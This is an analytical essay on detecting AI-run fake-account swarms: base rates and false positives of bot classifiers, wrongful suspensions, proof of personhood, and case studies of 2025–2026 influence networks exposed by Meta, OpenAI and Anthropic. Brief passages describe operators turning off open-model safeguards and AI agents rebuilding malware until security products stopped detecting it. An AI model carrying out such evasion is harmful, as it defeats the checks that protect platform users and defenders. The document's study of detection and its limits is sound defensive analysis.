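### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through this problem for a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. The computers log a million records a day, and two intrusions leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records are hostile. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 100,000 also raises about 10 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 67%. If it catches only 70% of the hostile records, precision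 falls to 58%. If it catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%.

Axelsson thought most people would stop trusting a system long before its precision fell that low. Research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested they would have lost trust by the time half the alarms were false. Axelsson also compared published detectors with the required false positive rate. Some signature detectors came close, but the anomaly detectors had rates at least ten times too high, although their results all came from one study.

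The same calculation applies to a platform. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a platform has 500 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to a swarm and the rest are genuine. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 4,750 swarm accounts and about 500,000 genuine ones. Its precision is 0.9%. Catching the other 250 swarm accounts would barely change this, whereas a lower false positive rate would help a great deal:

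| False positive rate | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 90% |

Confirming that a detector wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 genuine accounts would be hard. If it flags none of n genuine accounts in a test, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The platform would therefore need to test the detector on about 300,000 accounts that it knew to be genuine, and the detector could not flag any of them. Echeverría and colleagues had 31,505 real users for their tests of bot classifiers, and Viswanath and colleagues had 1,274.

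Fake accounts in general are much more common than members of one swarm. According to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. If 5% of the 500 million accounts were fake and the detector caught 95% of them, its precision would be 98%. Nearly all the accounts it correctly flagged would be cruder fakes, so its precision would hardly change if it missed the entire swarm.

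### Checking in stages

A platform can run a check that takes few resources on every account and save more demanding checks for the accounts it flags. Suppose the platform adds a second and a third check, each of which flags 95% of the swarm accounts that reach it. If the checks make independent errors, each also flags 1% of the genuine accounts that reach it. If their errors are correlated, each might flag 20% of those genuine accounts, because an account that one check wrongly flags is more likely to be wrongly flagged by the next.

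| Checks completed | Swarm accounts still flagged | Genuine accounts still flagged (independent errors) | Precision | Genuine accounts still flagged (correlated errors) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,750 | 500,000 | 0.9% | 500,000 | 0.9% |
| Two | 4,513 | 5,000 | 47% | 100,000 | 4% |
| Three | 4,287 | 50 | 99% | 20,000 | 18% |

Two checks tend to make the same errors when they react to the same unusual behaviour. A real person who uses a scheduling tool, for example, could set off both a test of posting rhythm and a test of which app sent the posts. A check for shared devices would be less likely to repeat that mistake. Human reviewers can also repeat a detector's mistakes. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that people who label accounts often rely on naive ideas of what a bot looks like, and that Botometer's training data included some of the genuine accounts they had mislabelled.

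The platform can also raise the base rate by examining fewer accounts. The detector in the mayoral example had a precision of 90% because a tenth of the 10,000 accounts that commented on the race were fake. If the platform ran it on all 500 million accounts, the same detector would flag 800 of the candidate's accounts and about five million genuine ones.

However, the platform needs a reason to look at that particular race. If it monitored a thousand such races and only one had a swarm, the detector would flag about 100,000 genuine commenters along with the 800 fakes, and its precision would fall back below 1%.

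### Real people who were counted as bots

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) measured how the base rate affects Botometer, a Twitter bot classifier. They collected its daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The genuine accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots described themselves as bots.

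Botometer's AUC on these accounts was 0.85, but AUC does not depend on the base rate. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then weighted the sample so that bots made up 15%, the share Botometer's developers had assumed for Twitter. With a strict threshold from an earlier study, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and Botometer found only about a fifth of the bots. When German politicians were the only people in the sample, they made up 76% of the flagged accounts.

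Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked 27 wrongly flagged politicians by hand. Only one showed any automation, a link that copied Facebook posts to Twitter, and most of the others had simply been inactive. About 7% of the German politicians had Botometer scores above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another, so whether a researcher counted them as bots depended on the date. Botometer's next version performed better overall, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought it still had too little training data in languages other than English.

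Gallwitz and Kreil checked flagged accounts from two studies that used Botometer to count bots. The first study reported that up to 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold, Botometer flagged 52%. They examined 109 of these accounts, spread evenly through the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, and in one of those tweets a woman asked Microsoft for help with her account.

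The second study had counted nearly 198,000 bots among accounts that tweeted about vaccines. Of the 121 that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no automation. They included a paediatric nurse and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two had entered the data only because they shared an appeal containing the word "vaccinations", which sought a blood donor for a dog. The other five accounts used some automation but did not spread misinformation about vaccines.

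Gallwitz and Kreil also found circular reasoning in studies that use a classifier to count bots. The best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the researchers are trying to measure. With the more usual threshold, the share of bots among the parties' followers would have been 67% instead of 52%.

They go too far when they write that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. They could inspect only public activity, so they would have counted a bot that passed for human as a person. A year later Yang and Menczer described fox8, a botnet that Botometer had almost entirely missed. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) also describes biases in the field's methods, but presents them as problems researchers can overcome.

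### Wrongful suspensions in 2025 and 2026

When a platform makes the same mistakes, people lose their accounts. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that X told British MPs it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam. Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. If 1% of Meta's actions were mistaken, they affected 11 million genuine accounts.

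Meta publishes an error rate for content, but this does not show how often it wrongly bans accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten pieces of content removed from Facebook and Instagram had broken no rule. These mistakes amounted to less than one in a thousand of all pieces of content users produced, so a low false positive rate again occurred alongside a substantial share of wrong removals. In the first half of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

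Other evidence on accounts comes from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under EU law. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which over 5,000 fell within its remit. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases, and that the centre overturned 35% of those suspensions. The 35% figure does not estimate how many suspensions are wrong overall, because the users chose to complain and the platforms supplied evidence for only a few. The suspensions also covered many kinds of violation. The centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, which may be of little use if a platform suspended someone for sharing a device with fake accounts.

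Mistakes can also come in bursts. In March 2026, X's head of product confirmed that a faulty spam filter had wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The next month, X was suspending 208 accounts a minute, or about 300,000 a day. These included second accounts that people used privately to like and bookmark posts, according to Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, which summarises WIRED's reporting. A platform could not prepare for either episode by measuring its false positive rate in an ordinary week.

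### Who is likely to look abnormal

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1% of the 500 million users belong to a group that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the time. That group would make up half of the genuine users flagged, even though the overall rate was still 0.1%.

Activists risk being flagged because they coordinate. Gallwitz and Kreil found that some accounts in Botometer's training data were labelled as bots because they seemed to have joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. In a comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, one user wrote that wrongful bans had cut immigrant communities off from organisers who shared legal and health advice. The comment, published with the Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), is one user's testimony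 and does not show how often this happens.

Language can also put people at a disadvantage. Botometer separated US politicians from bots with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for German politicians was only 0.77. The German politicians mostly wrote in their own language, so the result does not directly measure the risk to people who write in a second one. Those who use an AI assistant also risk being flagged by text detectors.

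Assistive tools may also mislead detectors that examine how someone operates a website. A blind person who uses a screen reader may move between buttons with the keyboard instead of a pointer, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, much as pasting does. Missing pointer movements and pasted text both helped Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria recognise AI agents. Privacy tools could have the same effect. In June 2026 PiunikaWeb collected complaints from Brave browser users whom X had flagged for "inauthentic behavior", though nobody had confirmed that the browser was the cause.

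People who do very little online also risk being flagged as fake, which is easy to overlook. The inactive politicians, the followers with a single tweet and the X users who only liked and bookmarked posts had all left little evidence that they were human.

### What a flag should lead to

A measure against a flagged account is worth taking if

pB > (1 − p)H

where p is the probability that the account is fake, B is the benefit of applying the measure to a fake account and H is the harm of applying it to a genuine one. With a precision of 0.9%, suspending every flagged account makes sense only if removing one swarm account does about 105 times as much good as a wrongful suspension does harm.

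Wrongly disabling a real person's account can cause severe harm. In a submission to the Oversight Board (2026), a researcher described users who had lost work opportunities, contacts and thousands in earnings after Meta mistakenly disabled their accounts. McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that users often cannot appeal or find out how to.

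Doing nothing also does harm, because a swarm that stays up can keep misleading people. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. A platform could wait for more evidence before it suspends an account, and use milder measures in the meantime. If a correct suspension helped the platform as much as a wrongful one harmed the user, suspensions would need a precision above 50% to do more good than harm. A measure with half the benefit and a hundredth of the harm would need only about 2%.

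A platform could reduce a flagged account's reach by not counting its likes when ranking posts, which would weaken a swarm but do little harm to a genuine user. Hiding the user's own posts is more serious, especially if the platform does not tell them. Instagram has a tool that is supposed to tell people about such restrictions. LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) describes a study in which creators called the tool "performative transparency".

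Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordination, so that wrongly flagged people can object. They also suggest labelling posts that probably come from a swarm, so that readers can choose to hide them. But disclosure would also reveal to an operator which accounts the platform had flagged, and a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents labelled.

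Human review works better on a short list. At five minutes per account, reviewing the 505,000 accounts flagged by the first check would take 42,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 23 people. A second check whose errors are independent of the first's would reduce the list to 9,500 accounts, which would take about 800 hours to review.

Meta has given AI a larger role in bans and appeals. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes a couple who lost an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers when Meta banned them for fraud and rejected their appeal. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that the bans in the five cases the New York Times raised came from older tools. Even if the new tools are more accurate, an appeal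 reviewed by a similar model using the same evidence is a weak safeguard, because the model is likely to repeat the original mistake.

### Proof of personhood

A platform could instead ask the owner of a flagged account for proof of personhood, meaning evidence that the owner is a real person. If each person could verify only one account, someone who wanted a thousand verified accounts would need a thousand people to cooperate. The check would work however well the accounts imitated human behaviour. It would also help people who use AI to draft their comments, since they could prove that they are real without proving that they wrote every word.

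Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger evidence of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but they do not think it would solve the problem. Biometric checks, such as face or iris scans, create privacy risks, and a real-identity rule could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting verified people post anonymously, using cryptography to confirm that an account belongs to a verified person without telling the platform who that person is.

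Millions of people online also have no identity documents, and others may refuse to show them. Suppose 5% of genuine users could not or would not provide proof of identity. If the platform asked everyone flagged by the first check for proof, it would lock out 25,000 genuine users to remove at most 4,750 swarm accounts. If it asked only those also flagged by a second check, it would lock out about 250 genuine users if the two checks had independent errors, or 5,000 if the errors were correlated. The last figure could be higher if people who looked abnormal were also less likely to have documents.

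An operator could respond by renting identities. At a hypothetical $10 each, a thousand identities would cost $10,000, which a mayoral campaign might well afford. The people renting them out could pass the check themselves and then let a language model run the accounts. Hijackers could also take over accounts that had already passed. Schroeder and colleagues recommend periodic re-verification to counter hijacking, but someone renting out an identity could pass the check again. Some influence operations already work through real people. Meta reported in 2025 that a Russian operation had used freelance social media managers in Africa who did not know what they were part of. These freelancers could presumably have proved they were human.

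## What exposed the AI-run networks found in 2025 and 2026

Influence operators were already using AI when Meta removed three networks linked to China, Iran and Romania in 2025. According to SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks*, the China-linked network used AI-generated personas to spread pro-Beijing messages in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. By August 2026, Meta was identifying generative AI in every influence network it disclosed. Some operators used it only for profile photos, while others automated the production of text, images and video.

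These cases show detection working outside experiments, but companies usually say much more about what a network did than about the clue that first exposed it.

### Nine networks in Meta's August report

Besides Doppelganger and its offshoots, Meta describes nine networks. The account figures combine Facebook and Instagram but leave out Pages:

| Origin and main targets | Accounts removed | Page followers | Instagram followers | How Meta found it |
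|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel; eight countries | 1,259 | 32,500 | 248,000 | Own investigation |
| Iran; Azerbaijan | 111 | 23,600 | 77,200 | Not stated |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; US and Europe | 88 | – | 500 | Not stated |
| Iran; US | 35 | – | 79,400 | Own investigation |
| Iran; Africa | 34 | 12,800 | 4,200 | Not stated |
| Russia; Europe, Middle East and Africa | 16 | 64,600 | – | Not stated |
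| Russia; France and other Western countries | 15 | 200 | 200 | Information from OpenAI |
| France and Spain; France and Africa | 14 | 184,200 | 5,400 | Not stated |
| Russia; Hungary | 6 | 15,200 | – | Own investigation |

"Own investigation" is vague, because an investigation can start from an anomaly, a signature or a complaint. The size of the networks is more informative. SynchroTrap, the system Facebook used in 2013 to find accounts that acted together, discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. That minimum would have excluded every network in the table except the Israeli one. To find a network of 6 or 35 accounts, investigators probably need another starting point, such as a technical indicator or a tip.

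The number of accounts is also a poor guide to a network's reach. The operators in France and Spain had only 14 accounts but the most Page followers, partly because they spent about $21,400 on ads. They first attracted an audience with patriotic ads that avoided politics, then added political posts. Meta does not report how many followers were genuine or whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

Some of the patterns Meta mentions could have exposed these networks. The operators of the Hungarian campaign created some Pages months in advance, posted ordinary news on them, and renamed them simultaneously just before the campaign. The simultaneous renaming is a group-level anomaly, since unrelated Pages rarely change names together. The network from France and Spain shared ads with known Russian operations, and a platform could match those ads as a signature. But Meta doesn't say whether it noticed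 these patterns before it found the networks or during the investigations that followed.

### Automated comments and coded strings

The Israeli for-hire network, with 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts, seems to have been the most automated of the nine. Its software wrote comments in bulk by sending requests to an AI platform through the platform's API. The operators called their tactic "Mother-Child". The mothers were presumably the main accounts, which posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists. The children commented on the mothers' posts so that more people would see those posts.

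The child accounts had to keep returning to the mother accounts, however varied their comments were. A group-level detector could look for this dependence without reading the comments, although it would have to distinguish the child accounts from real fans. Meta says only that it found the network while investigating suspected coordinated inauthentic behaviour in the region.

The operators also aimed a small cluster of automated accounts at New York City's mayoral campaign. These accounts posted in local Facebook groups and commented on Facebook, much as the fictional mayoral candidate's accounts do. If they commented mainly on other people's posts, they would have clustered less around the network's own accounts and been harder to find by the Mother-Child pattern. Meta gives no figures for the cluster's size or for how many New Yorkers saw its comments.

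The operators of the gift-card scam network, which had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, put coded strings in their posts. Meta believes they used the strings to track their campaigns, as legitimate marketers do. A platform that notices such a string can search for it as a signature. The network's shared devices would have linked the accounts even without the strings.

User reports were a weak source of clues. The network flooded Facebook groups with AI-generated images and emotional religious or political posts, then contacted people who responded and told them they had won a prize. Many users took the posts for ordinary unwanted content and, Meta warns, may never have reported them. The number of accounts shows the network's scale, but Meta does not say how many people lost money.

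### Campaigns run by AI agents

The most automated campaigns came to light in September 2026. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents on social media. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating its messages.

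The campaigns fit several parts of Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a malicious swarm, since the agents worked towards shared aims on several platforms with little human involvement. It is less clear whether the agents had persistent identities or adapted to the people who replied to them. Frenkel and colleagues describe the campaigns as crude.

*NYT*, the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, says that the US intelligence community and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private firms in Israel. Intelligence agencies may have evidence that no platform holds, such as intercepted messages, so their success is weak evidence that a platform could have found the same accounts from the accounts' behaviour.

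One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The investigation found that it had used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run roughly 1,000 fake accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to detect this.

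Sellek's version also differs from the general description of the campaigns in that IntelEye's agents did not have to open accounts themselves. IntelEye bought 10,000 existing accounts and gave agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents used them to comment on posts and boost engagement, without much success, according to Sellek. The mixture of posts for and against Netanyahu would fit either a research project or an attempt to inflame an argument, but even a research test puts fake comments in front of real voters if it runs on live platforms.

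IntelEye's accounts resemble the Israeli network in Meta's report, which also had about a thousand accounts and automated its comments. But Meta names no company and does not list Israel among the targeted countries. Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026), an Israeli news report on the investigation, says that the Iranian agents' accounts posed as Americans. The 35 Iranian accounts that Meta removed did the same. Neither resemblance is strong enough to treat the two cases as one.

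Outside investigators found further networks that autumn. Ettinger (2026), in *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?*, reports that the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter identified more than 100 AI-generated profiles that posed as Israelis, promoted the far-right party Otzma Yehudit, and attacked its rivals and allies. In November, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced a network that had published thousands of posts supporting the chip maker Nvidia and opposing limits on chip exports. It linked the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Neither case adds much to the evidence on autonomous swarms, because an AI-generated profile does not prove that an AI agent chooses the posts.

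### How common are agent-run accounts?

Two Six Technologies, a US security contractor, found little use of agents on X. Meta reported in August that it had not seen threat actors use agentic AI at scale. Both findings are consistent with the New York Times investigation, because a few campaigns with thousands of accounts could be the first of their kind and still be a tiny part of a large platform.

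But Two Six Technologies could count only the agents it recognised, so its figure would be too low if some passed for people. The company also has a commercial interest because it sells protection against online threats, though that would give it a more obvious reason to exaggerate the number of agents than to understate it.

Removal totals don't show what exposed the accounts or how many of them agents ran. A large total may also be routine for the platform. X removed 200,000 accounts in August 2026, but that April it had been suspending 208 a minute, a rate that reaches 200,000 in about 16 hours.

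### What AI companies saw in their own logs

An AI company can sometimes find an operation without examining social media, as OpenAI did with the Russian network built around the "International Burke Institute", a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute. OpenAI banned the accounts and tipped off Meta.

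The operators had built unusually complete personas. They made profile photographs and videos of the same non-existent analysts and journalists, and uploaded research papers by fictitious authors to real academic sites. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's website listed experts who had died before it was founded, and contacted one supposed author who did not know the site was using her name. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank. It had only about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram.

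OpenAI's next case seems to have spread much further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two groups of accounts that the company banned in October. One belonged to "Dark Clark", a Russian operation that tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it for the campaign's own content.

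Dark Clark presented itself publicly as a research platform, apparently controlled through a fake persona named Mia Clark. OpenAI believes that its employees in Latin America did not know they were working for Russians. A detector of AI-written text would have found little, and an account-level detector would have correctly classified these employees as human. The operators exposed themselves by describing their work to a chatbot. An operator's carelessness also exposed the fox8 botnet, though through public posts rather than private prompts.

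Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these reports to superiors also revealed information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A platform could find every account in such a campaign from its public activity and still not know who was paying for it.

OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, which rates from one to six how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI had never disrupted a Category Five operation. Some of the evidence may overstate the operation's success, because people who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate. The other October case, an Iranian operation, placed almost 100 articles under false bylines and posted comments in bulk.

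Other operations that OpenAI exposed barely spread. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI rated one of them Category One because most of the posts it identified received little or no engagement and the activity stayed on X. This group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, so OpenAI was assessing an attack on itself.

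Anthropic published nine cases of influence operations in September. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reports that some groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to promote the same political view over a week. Social media companies can detect such an operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic says "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built". Early detection is an advantage if Anthropic warns the platforms in time.

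Some of Anthropic's cases did not involve fake accounts. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to produce articles. DiResta also cautions that it is uncertain whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion, even when they produce more and better material.

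Prompts can be as ambiguous as posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or part of an operation, such as translating a text or creating a website. A request for forty comments on a housing scheme might come from a novelist, a teacher or the mayoral candidate's firm. AI companies can search for signatures, such as prompts that mention a known front organisation, or for anomalies in how a customer uses the model. Either way, they face the same base-rate problem as platforms, because nearly all their customers are innocent.

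### A warning about signatures

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking case that is relevant to fake accounts. A group linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it passed. Publishing a new signature used to give defenders time, because attackers had to replace their tools by hand. Anthropic warns that capable attackers may now get past new signatures faster than defenders can develop them.

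Hackers can obtain a security product and test malware against it in private. Operators of fake accounts cannot do this with a social platform's detectors, which run on the platform's own computers. They learn about the detectors mainly by losing accounts, often without knowing which behaviour was responsible. This makes testing and adjusting slower and more expensive, although an operator with thousands of cheap accounts can afford many attempts.

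Meta has also seen scammers increasingly use AI to produce web addresses that imitate known brands, and these appear faster than traditional signature-based defences can handle.

### Why open models remove the AI company's view

OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate these operations because the operators sent their prompts to the companies' servers. The companies could see what the customers asked for, link related customers and close their accounts. The developer of an open model instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer then receives no prompts and has no customer account to close.

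The developer also cannot rely on the safeguards it built into the model. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the operators had turned off the relevant safeguards in most of the agent-run campaigns. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Another company that offers the open model through its website may see an operator's prompts, but an operator who wants privacy can avoid such services.

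The most automated campaigns used agents based on open models, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have learned of them only if the operators had also used ChatGPT or Claude. Dark Clark, the operation with the highest published rating for spread, relied heavily on people and was discovered through its use of ChatGPT. Published cases may therefore make effective campaigns look less automated than they are.

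The Israeli network in Meta's report falls between these two types of case. It automated its comments but sent its requests through an AI platform's API. The platform could therefore have seen the instructions for the comments, depending on how it stored and checked its customers' requests. Meta does not name the platform or say whether the platform noticed anything.

When an operator uses an open model, social media companies still have evidence from the accounts' registrations, network addresses and devices, and agents that comment for the same client may still act alike. But the companies don't get the kind of early warning that led Meta to the Burke network, so they have to wait for the accounts to do something detectable.

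### Does behavioural detection "remain effective"?

Meta concludes that behavioural detection approaches "remain effective" against influence operations that use AI. It says it identified the networks in its report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, and that operators find these hard to mask entirely, even with AI.

The argument has some force, because all the disclosed networks used AI and their convincing text and photographs were not enough to protect them. Several operators had also taken precautions such as hiding their network addresses, buying profiles from account farms or keeping reserve accounts. The Burke network is a partial exception. Meta found it only after OpenAI shared information, so behavioural signals did not provide the first clue, though they may have helped Meta identify the remaining accounts.

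A more serious problem is that Meta's report can include only the networks Meta detected. The nine in the table could have been all the influence networks on its platforms, or there could have been about 90 if Meta catches one in ten. The report would look the same either way, so it shows that Meta's methods can catch networks that use AI, but not what share of them they catch.

An older Meta statistic has the same weakness. In a statement published by openparliament.ca, a record of proceedings in the Canadian parliament, Meta said it had disabled more than two billion fake accounts that year and had identified over 99% of them before any user reported them. The 99% is a share of the accounts Meta disabled, so it doesn't reflect how many fakes went undetected. Meta also estimates how many fake accounts remain on Facebook, but that figure covers fake accounts in general, so it is little help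 in judging how many sophisticated influence networks the company misses.

The word "remain" also implies a comparison with the past. If Meta's detection rate had fallen from 80% to 40% while the number of networks doubled, it would have disclosed as many networks as before. Reports from AI companies are no better for measuring such trends. Anthropic says it selects notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and operators who tell a chatbot about their work are probably easier to catch than those who don't.

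### How to test Meta's judgement

In the most direct test, an independent team would plant, say, 20 small networks of AI agent accounts without telling the platform's investigators which accounts they were. If the investigators found 15, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, but with so few networks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The networks would also have to vary in sophistication, since a platform that finds 20 crude networks might still miss a sophisticated one.

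Such a test has to avoid deceiving the public. The team could post only about harmless subjects, or the platform could hide the posts from real users. But hidden accounts would receive no replies from real people, and a detector might learn to recognise them by the lack of replies, as it could with the simulated bots in BotSim.

IntelEye's project came close to an accidental version of this test. About 9,000 of its 10,000 accounts did not work, but the platforms may not have blocked all of them for being fake, since some may have been unusable when IntelEye bought them. A platform can also block an old account bought from a dealer without noticing that an AI agent is running it. The thousand or so accounts that did work are more relevant to Meta's claim, but judging it would require knowing how long they lasted.

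Two earlier studies are partial precedents. Cresci and colleagues checked whether Twitter had removed known spambots, and Viswanath and colleagues bought likes to learn which accounts delivered them. Both studies predate accounts run by language models, but platforms and independent researchers could reuse their designs.

An outside auditor with full access to the platform's data could instead examine a sample of ordinary accounts. A random sample would be nearly useless for finding a swarm. If 5,000 of 500 million accounts belonged to one, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The auditor would do better to sample accounts that comment on a particular election.

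Networks that outsiders find can also help estimate a platform's detection rate. Suppose independent investigators uncover ten networks, and the platform had already found six of them. This suggests a detection rate of about 60%. If the platform had found 30 networks in total, there would be about 30 × 10/6 = 50 altogether. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes the two searches are independent. If both the platform and the outsiders tend to find careless operators, the true detection rate is lower than 60%.

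FakeReporter's and Model Republic's discoveries could contribute to such an estimate only if the platforms disclosed whether they already knew about the accounts. For its own cases, Meta could publish the first clue to each network and the time between the network's first post and its removal. Six years of such figures would show whether networks that use AI last longer than older ones, though only among the networks Meta caught.
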